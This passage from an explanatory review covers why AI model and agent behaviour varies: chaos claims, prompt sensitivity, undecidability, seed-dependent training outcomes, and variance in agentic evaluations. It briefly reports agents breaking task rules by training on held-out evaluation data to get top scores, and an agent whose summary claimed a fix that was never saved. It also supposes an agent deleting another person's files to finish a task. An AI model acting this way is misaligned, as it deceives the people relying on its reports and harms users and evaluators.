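Two texts can diverge and still have the same outcome, as Du and colleagues' programming test showed. The distance between internal states cannot show whether an answer has changed from right to wrong.

### Stronger claims of chaos

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models are chaotic systems and that their ability to reason comes from this chaos. It proposes a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for each layer. Part of its evidence is that the numbers inside a 40-layer model grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.32 per layer in the early layers and 1.08 later. But this growth describes the size of one internal state, whereas chaos concerns how two nearby states separate. If both states grow by the same factor, their relative difference stays the same.

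Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, provides a better case by modifying how the model generates text. At each step, the model averages the lists of numbers that represent all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this "soft token" back as its next input instead of choosing a single token. If "No" has a probability of 0.731 and "Yes" 0.269, the next input is a blend of the two in those proportions. The prompt stays fixed and each soft token replaces the last, so the text does not grow.

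This removes the obstacle that Jaca and colleagues faced, because the state can now change by any small amount. Jones ran the loop in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found positive finite-time exponents in all three model families, though at some settings the loop settled into repeating text. In four long series of runs with no other intervention, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. Even here, the label "chaotic" is provisional, because in two samples of 192 loops that looked chaotic, 16 and 49 eventually fell into a cycle, some after more than 90,000 steps.

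Jones also tested how these loops respond to changes in the batch, which cause most rounding differences on a commercial service. Even in double precision, a different batch layout changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The same model's sensitivity to rounding can therefore differ greatly between settings.

These results do not carry over to ordinary chatbots, which sample tokens and add them to a growing text. Jones describes that process as a different system. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft-token loop becomes greedy decoding with a fixed prompt. The loop can then take only as many values as there are tokens, so it has to repeat. The findings are more relevant to experimental models that reason by feeding their internal numbers back without turning them into words.

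### Sensitivity to wording

A changed comma is a much larger difference than a rounding error because it changes the tokens the model receives. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the questions and worked examples in a prompt the same and changed only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Answer". The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model released that year, differed between formats by as much as 76 percentage points. Using larger models, adding examples or training models to follow instructions did not remove the effect. A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so testers could not simply agree on the best format.

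The 76-point difference is the largest the group found, and the model is now old. Later work suggests that part of such differences comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Under rigid marking rules, such as requiring an exact string of text, scores varied considerably between templates. When a language model judged whether each answer meant the right thing, scores varied much less and the ranking of the models was more stable. A strict rule can mark a correct answer wrong because the template led the model to write "the second option" instead of "B".

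Better marking does not remove the effect on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini difficult science questions 100 times each under several phrasings. Polite wording raised the success rate on some questions and lowered it on others, and the researchers found it hard to predict which. Islam and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which instructions to play a role turned 13.78 percent of a model's correct answers into wrong ones.

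This sensitivity is not chaos in the sense of a Lyapunov exponent, because there is no natural scale for the distance between wordings such as "ANSWER" and "Answer:", and so no small difference whose growth could be measured. It also involves no chance, since with greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic each wording has exactly one reply, which a tester can find by trying it. The unpredictability comes from not knowing which wording the next user will choose. If a model answers correctly for 7 of 10 equally likely wordings, the tester faces the same 70 percent chance of a correct answer as when 70 of 100 random seeds produce one. An evaluation can measure the effect of wording separately from the effect of the seed.

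### Questions that no general method can answer

Suppose an observer knows everything about a system: the weights, the full text of the request, the seed, the kernels and the size of every batch. Laplace's demon could predict the system's behaviour from this knowledge because it could also carry out any calculation. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method, even by an observer who can read every line of the code.

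The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a programmer claims to have one, called Oracle. A rival can write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Oracle to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Oracle's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When the rival gives Contrary its own code, Oracle's answer about it is wrong in either case.

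Henry Rice extended this result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it. Suppose a company wants a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain password. Someone could take any program, block its output, and add an instruction at the end to print the password. The new program prints the password exactly when the original program stops. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

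These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, including programs with unlimited time and memory. They do not prove that nobody can predict or verify an AI system, although they are sometimes cited as proof of this. A chatbot whose replies end after at most 1,000 tokens always stops, so anyone with its complete starting state can run it on a particular request and see whether it prints the password.

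A computer could in principle even find out whether any request below a given length would make the model print the password, because the number of such requests is finite. But there are far too many possible requests of only 20 tokens for any computer to try them all.

Rice's theorem also permits proofs about particular programs. Jones used arithmetic that strictly bounds every rounding error to prove that one soft-token loop of a real model has an eight-step cycle that attracts nearby states. Such proofs are laborious and so far cover very narrow properties, but they show that a trained network can be analyzed mathematically.

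The theorems apply more directly to an agent that can write and run its own programs without a time limit. No general method can determine whether such an agent will ever take a given action. If the agent has to stop after an hour, a simulation could again answer the question. But the simulation would have to include every website and person the agent deals with, and for an observer outside a laboratory this is a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

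### Running the program, and looking for shortcuts

Replaying a computation predicts its result perfectly, but the prediction may arrive no earlier than the result. A useful forecast has to use less computation or take less time than the run.

Turing's argument also limits how fast a predictor can be. Suppose a predictor could always work out in a few thousand steps what any program does within a million. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what was predicted, all well within a million steps. So no single method can predict every program much faster than running it.

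The physicist Stephen Wolfram went further in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) and earlier papers. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out all its steps. Adding 3 a million times is reducible, since multiplication gives 3,000,000 at once. Wolfram's favourite candidate for an irreducible process is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Nobody has found a simple formula for that column or proved that none exists.

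No one has proved that language models are irreducible, and in practice their exact text is partly predictable with less computation. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up large models, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time because the small model's predictions are often correct. They tend to be wrong where the large model's choice is hard to predict, and getting the exact text at those steps still requires the full computation.

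Predicting less than the exact text may also help. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, looked for features of cellular automata that follow simpler rules than the individual cells do. One of their examples is rule 146, which produces complicated, disorderly patterns. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black.

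They divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. After three steps of the detailed rule, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. A run of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. An observer can predict that a run of 20 blocks will disappear after 30 steps without tracking individual cells. This description leaves out most of the pattern but predicts the blocks exactly.

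Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for most of the simplest cellular automata. At least one of these automata can carry out any computation, so many questions about its details are undecidable. Their result shows that a system's large-scale features can be predictable even when its details are irreducible.

It does not show that the features people care about are among the predictable ones. The two researchers could search for any grouping of cells that worked, while an evaluator has to predict a particular feature, such as whether an answer is correct or an action is harmful. Experiments are needed to find out whether that feature can be predicted accurately with little compute, such as those in which Zhou and colleagues forecast the success of navigation agents.

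### Predicting a more capable system

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

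This argument is persuasive for an observer who has only their own judgement. A beginner who could foresee every move of a chess grandmaster could play those moves and would no longer be a beginner. But the argument does not apply to someone who has a copy of the system. A beginner with a copy of a chess program, including its settings and starting state, can predict all the program's moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them. Yampolskiy could answer that the beginner and the copy together are as capable as the original. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from one about human limits to one about access and computing power, which a developer may have and a user may not.

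The conclusion is also limited to the claim that a weaker observer will fail to predict some decisions. Greater ability can even make a system easier to predict. If a model nearly always gives the correct answer to "Is 91 a prime number?", anyone who can divide 91 by 7 can predict its answer. A weaker model that is right 73 percent of the time is harder to predict.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that outcomes can be predictable even when the actions leading to them are not. A spectator who can't guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. The Elo rating system quantifies such forecasts without using any information about the moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−1), or about 0.91 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Yampolskiy's claim is about specific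 actions, so it is compatible with such forecasts.

Such forecasts depend on conditions that chess meets unusually well. Both players are known to want to win, the rules define winning, and the ratings summarise many earlier games of the same kind. An evaluator may know much less about an AI agent. If the instructions are ambiguous, the evaluator may misjudge the agent's goal, and a more capable agent is then more likely to achieve something the evaluator did not expect. A forecast of the outcome can also miss harm done along the way. For example, an evaluator might correctly predict that an agent will finish a programming task without predicting whether it will delete another person's files to do so.

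## Differences between models trained in the same way

Training also involves random choices. If a developer trains a model again with the same program, data and settings but a new random seed, the new model will have different weights and answer some questions differently.

Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors, then repeats the process many thousands of times. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. It may also control random changes to the examples, such as flipping a photograph, and which parts of the network the program switches off at each step. Rounding differences in the arithmetic add some variation that the seed doesn't control.

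A recipe here means everything the developer chooses except the seed: the data, the network design and the training settings.

### How two runs end with different weights

Suppose a tiny model computes a × (first clue) + b × (second clue), where a clue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the training data the clues always appear together, and the correct result is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit this data perfectly. If one run starts with a = 0.5 and b = 0, its result is 0.5 too low when the clues are present. Both weights affect the result equally, so training raises each by 0.25, to a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. A run that starts with a = 0 and b = 0.5 ends at a = 0.25 and b = 0.75.

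No test drawn from the same data can distinguish these two models. But if a new case contains only the first clue, one model gives 0.75 and the other 0.25, so with a cut-off of 0.5 they give opposite answers.

The two runs in this example end exactly as far apart as they started. In networks with several layers, a much smaller initial difference is enough to produce different models. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 models for each. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.22 when the only variation came from unrepeatable arithmetic. It was only 0.26 when all the sources varied together.

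They then changed one weight in the first layer by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was still 0.21 percentage points. In one comparison, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. After 500 passes, the two models scored 90.12 and 90.0 percent.

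The scores become similar again because every run keeps reducing its errors on the same data, but the models remain different. Pairs of models trained after one-bit changes disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images, compared with 10.7 percent when every source of randomness varied. The same one-bit change did not alter the predictions of a single-layer model.

Someone who fixes every seed and uses repeatable arithmetic can reproduce a trained model exactly. In Summers and Dinneen's test, repeatable arithmetic slowed the affected operations by about 15 percent. But knowing the starting point almost exactly does little to help predict which images a new run will get wrong, and no one has found a way to predict this without running the training. For an observer who cannot do that, the uncertainty about which images the model will get wrong is irreducible.

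### Why much of this variation may be harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that models trained in the same way differ much less in quality than in test scores. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times. Its accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. A developer who kept the highest-scoring run would therefore probably gain little.

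He found that a run's errors on different images are almost independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the runs and another by 60.7 percent. If the errors were independent, 22.0 percent of runs would get both right, and 21.8 percent did. Independent errors on all 10,000 images would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points across runs, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the trained models. Because variances add, those differences have a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points.

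Jordan also argues that some variation between runs is unavoidable. The argument relies on other researchers' discovery that, of the images that 70 percent of runs call cats, about 70 percent are cats. If all runs gave the same answer for every image, this pattern would require 100 percent of those answers to be correct. So if a training recipe follows the pattern and its models still make mistakes, the models must disagree on some images.

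This is reassuring about averages, but one run may still get a particular image right and the next get it wrong. Jordan also reports two exceptions. The first is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, an early language model from Google, the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The second is test data unlike the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

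### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already reported a striking example of the exception for unfamiliar data in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test.

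The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to detect models that answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy varied far less between seeds on most other types of sentence in this test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that succeeded on such pairs and those that failed occupy separate regions of low error, with higher error between them.

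In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The recipe for the tiny model with two clues is an example.

Underspecification differs from a flaw learned from the training data. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a network can improve its training score by looking for ink, and every run is likely to learn this. When the training recipe is underspecified, different solutions fit the data equally well, and the random seed determines which one the network learns. An evaluator can often tell which problem is present by retraining with different seeds, because a flaw learned from the data appears in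 all the models, while one caused by underspecification appears in only some.

The group trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones, and a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly helped to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence from ten skin-disease models was weaker. Chance could easily explain the variation between them on three of the four skin types tested, and may also explain the one positive result.

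D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured the correlation between each model's ratings and the actual share of women in different occupations. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the model's accuracy. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected it.

### Repeated training of newer language models

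BERT is small and old, and it does not generate text the way a chatbot does. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generate text this way. It compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same data but differed in data order and initial weights.

Average accuracy was mostly stable. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and both after a sudden jump in training error. Agreement on individual answers was lower, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally popular options, two models with this level of agreement would choose the same option about 62 percent of the time.

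Average accuracy can also hide an ability that only some runs acquire. Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. They usually train one model per size, so they cannot see whether another seed would have given a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

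The researchers still found two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error. This addresses the objection that strict marking creates the groups by counting an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure.

Because retraining a large language model many times was too expensive, one study took Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset their last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained them further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, some versions of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored near 0 percent because they did not produce a valid choice, while others reached at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around that level or higher. The experiment shows that the random seed can determine whether a small model relearns an answer format,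 but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge in a large model trained from scratch.

Work from 2026 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, gives a mixed picture:

| Source | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | Reinforcement learning for programming, three seeds | Standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion |
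| *SD-Search* (2026) | Reinforcement learning for answering questions with a search tool, five seeds | Standard deviation of 0.8 points in the average score |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) | Training directed by AI agents, 4 billion weights, three seeds | Mostly 1 to 3 points, but 6.9 in one case |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) | Fine-tuning to reason in Greek, 35 billion weights, three seeds | Standard deviation of 4.4 points |
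| *ufakzeka-1* (2026) | Training a Turkish model with 151 million weights, three seeds | Helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 |

Larger models are not reliably more stable. The Greek model is the largest in the table but has one of the largest spreads. Part of each spread is the harmless kind that Jordan described. In *SD-Search*, the standard deviation was at most 1 point on tests with more than 3,000 questions but over 2 points on a test with 125.

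Some behaviours varied much more than others. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek and wrote chains of thought of similar length, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. A developer who had trained only one of them would not have known which of these behaviours would recur in another run.

### One model, its recipe and the next version

A test of one trained model is good evidence about that model. If a company plans to release exactly those weights, it does not matter to users how models trained with other seeds would have answered. The same test is weaker evidence that the training method works or that the next version will behave the same way.

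Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 independent trials on one model and finds a success rate of 80 percent. The margin of error for that model is about 0.8 points. If training runs differ with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points. The evaluator should expect a second run of the same recipe to score between about 68 and 92 percent. More trials on the first model would not narrow that range. A new version usually also has new data or settings, which adds uncertainty.

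Comparing training recipes also requires several runs of each, because results vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that the seed made more difference than any change to the data or recipe it tested. For the Turkish model, three runs of one recipe with different seeds covered nearly the whole range of helpfulness scores from the last fourteen versions, which included every recipe tried. A developer who ran each recipe once could easily have credited an improvement to a change that had no effect.

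A few seeds are enough to detect a difference between methods when it is large and consistent. The method in *SD-Search* averaged 42.8 percent and beat one competitor, which scored 40.4 percent, on all five seeds. It had no advantage over another, which scored 42.9 percent. But a few seeds give a very poor estimate of the spread between runs. The Greek experiment had three runs, and the 95 percent interval for its standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

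### The cost of repetition, and what can replace it

Zhao and colleagues call training many seeds at large scale prohibitively expensive. If one frontier run costs $100 million, ten runs with different seeds cost $1 billion, and the developer could have spent the extra $900 million on a larger model.

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs by Madaan and colleagues, each with 7 billion weights and 210 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10^21 operations. A single run with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly 2,700 times as many as one of those runs.

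Smaller models can replace large ones for some purposes. In the PolyPythias runs, measures of what the models had learned about language followed nearly the same course at every size. An analysis of weight statistics, fitted on smaller models, also identified the two bad runs at the largest size. However, it covered only ten large runs and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have saved little computing. Small models are a poor guide to the share of larger models that will acquire an ability, because that share changes with size.

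Pretraining once and repeating only the later stages takes less compute. This measures the variation those stages add but misses the variation from the pretraining seed, which was substantial in the BERT experiments. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states this limit for one of its experiments, where all the seeds started from the same partly trained model, so their spread does not describe the whole training process.

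## Variation in agents and in long reasoning

When a model works as an agent, two attempts at the same task can end very differently even though the model's weights are fixed, because each action changes what the model reads next. If an agent searches one folder instead of another, it gets different results, and all its later choices depend on them.

In one example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), an agent based on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, tried twice to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The temperature was zero, so only small differences in arithmetic or in the agent's surroundings could make the runs differ. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file where it expected to find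 the code, inserted the new lines in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

The example shows how a difference that would hardly matter in a chatbot's reply can lead an agent to take different actions. It does not prove that one word caused the failure, because the runs could have diverged again at any later step.

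### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, the chance would be about 90 percent.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why agents rarely finish long office tasks. The benchmark has 106 tasks in real business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. A program checks several results of each task, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right date. If each of 12 checks passes with probability 0.95, all of them pass in 54 percent of attempts (0.95^12). Real agents pass far fewer than 95 percent of checks, and Shi and colleagues call the agents' near-zero completion rates a mathematical inevitability.

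Their own results do not fit the formula well. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9 percent of the available points and completed 3.8 percent of the tasks. If a task had ten independent checks that each passed 43.9 percent of the time, the agent would complete only about 1 task in 3,800. The agent's actual completion rate was much higher because checks on the same task tend to pass or fail together.

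One reason is that some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its 100-step tasks and succeeds at 98 percent of steps on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 99 percent, but it completes 57 percent of the tasks, compared with the 37 percent it would complete if its success rate were 99 percent per step on every task.

Another reason is that one mistake can cause several failures. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to register a company as a customer but filled in the form incorrectly and registered the company's contact person instead. It then attached the invoices and a payment to the wrong customer. The mistake made four later checks fail and lost the agent 10 of the task's 33 points.

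Recovery from errors also raises the completion rate. If an agent makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten, 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 90 percent of 100-step tasks. However, agents do not always check their repairs. In another task, an agent noted that a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and opened the bill to correct it. It did not check whether the software had saved the change. Its final summary gave the correct date, but the bill still had the wrong one.

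All the agents passed fewer checks late in a task than early on. Errors carrying forward would produce this pattern, but so would agents stopping too soon or later checks being harder.

### The same agent, run again

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and return the results). They ran each of the six combinations on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check whether it has succeeded.

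The best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who ran an agent once could therefore mistake a lucky run for an improvement of two or three points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.5 points at the usual temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at temperature zero. The paper's summary reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, but its detailed results show this for only three of the six combinations.

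Greedy decoding did not make the scores steadier, and it sometimes lowered them. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4 percent with greedy decoding (temperature zero).

Runs of the same model and scaffold diverged early, with the first different token typically at position 5 at the usual temperature and position 56 at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this. An early difference may affect only the wording.

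An average over 500 tasks hides how much results on a single task can vary. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of one task. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored each resulting program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scored 0.715.

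In the main part of the study, researchers combined three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs, which was 0.0107. When the researchers compared the averages of three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28 to 44 percent of possible comparisons.

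Using a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091. The improvement was clear across about 300 runs, but if each model ran once, the smaller model would score higher 28 percent of the time. These figures come from one task and include the effects of any changes that the companies hosting the models made during the study.

Variation can also be useful, because a user can make several attempts and keep the best. Making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest raised the typical score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Rejecting attempts that broke the rules matters because 10 of the 312 runs in the main part did so, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those 10 included the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the highest score without checking would tend to choose a program that broke the rules.

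### The computer the agent works on

An agent that writes and tests programs can fail because its computer runs out of memory or time. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), memory and time limits can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with six allocations of computing resources. Scores under the most and least generous allocations differed by 6 points. Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model's ability. Larger allocations also let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

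Repeating the evaluation on the same computer would not remove this difference, because all the runs would have the same resource limits. For version 4.0, the developers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### At least one success, or success every time

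Whether variation between attempts matters depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can test each attempt needs only one that works, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to be right every time. Evaluators have a measure for each case. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one item

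pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator calculates these for each item and averages them over the items. The table compares three systems that each succeed in 60 percent of attempts on average.

| System | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60 percent of the time on every item | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the items and 30 percent on the rest | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
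| Always succeeds on 60 percent of items and never on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first system is the best choice for someone who can recognise a correct result and try again. The third is the most predictable, but retrying a task it has failed is useless.

These measures apply to repeated attempts at the same item. If five customers each bring a randomly chosen item, all three systems have the same chance of serving all five correctly, 0.6^5, or about 8 percent.

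Evaluators do not know p exactly, and using the observed success rate in its place makes the estimate of pass^k too high on average. If 6 of 10 trials succeed, for example, this method estimates pass^5 as 0.6^5, or 0.078. Bjarnason and colleagues instead use the fraction of all possible groups of five trials in which every trial succeeded. Ten trials give 252 such groups, and all five trials succeeded in 6 of them, so the estimate is 6/252, or 0.024.

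DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4 percent in the second scaffold, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and pass^5 about 0.5 percent. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, both would have been 34.4 percent. The agent was between these extremes. It solved some tasks reliably, and its results on others changed from run to run.

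### How much of the variation comes from the items

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, describes the same difference with one number. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

For the second system in the table, each item's success rate is 0.3 above or below the average, so the variance between items is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives an ICC of 0.375. The first system has an ICC of 0 and the third an ICC of 1.

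Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question from two tests, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA requires web searches, calculations and other tools, and has three levels of difficulty. FRAMES requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. The last column of the table, calculated from their published variances, shows how often two attempts at the same question would have different results.

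| Test | Model with web search | Success rate | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, two attempts by GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two attempts by GPT-4o, whose attempts rarely disagreed because they nearly always failed. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ICC that GPT-5 was much more consistent. GPT-5 had a higher ICC because it did well on some questions and badly on others, which increased the variance between questions more than the variance within them.

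The ICC therefore measures how well a single run separates questions that an agent can answer from those it cannot, but it is a poor measure of how predictable the agent is, especially for comparing agents with different success rates. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was less steady by both measures. Some of the variation may come from the test itself, since a language model graded the answers and the researchers counted any attempt longer than two minutes as a failure.

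### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent that reaches the same result every time can still be unreliable. It may fail when someone rephrases the request, or express great confidence in wrong answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

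| Dimension | What is measured | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on the task |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | Similarity of the share of each action type between runs |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | Number of edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Same cost, time and other resources | Spread relative to the average |
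| Robustness | Faulty tools | Success rate with faults divided by the normal rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Changed data formats and tool names | The same ratio |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions | The same ratio |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
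| Predictability | Both together | 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence |
| Safety | Rule violations | Share of tasks without any |
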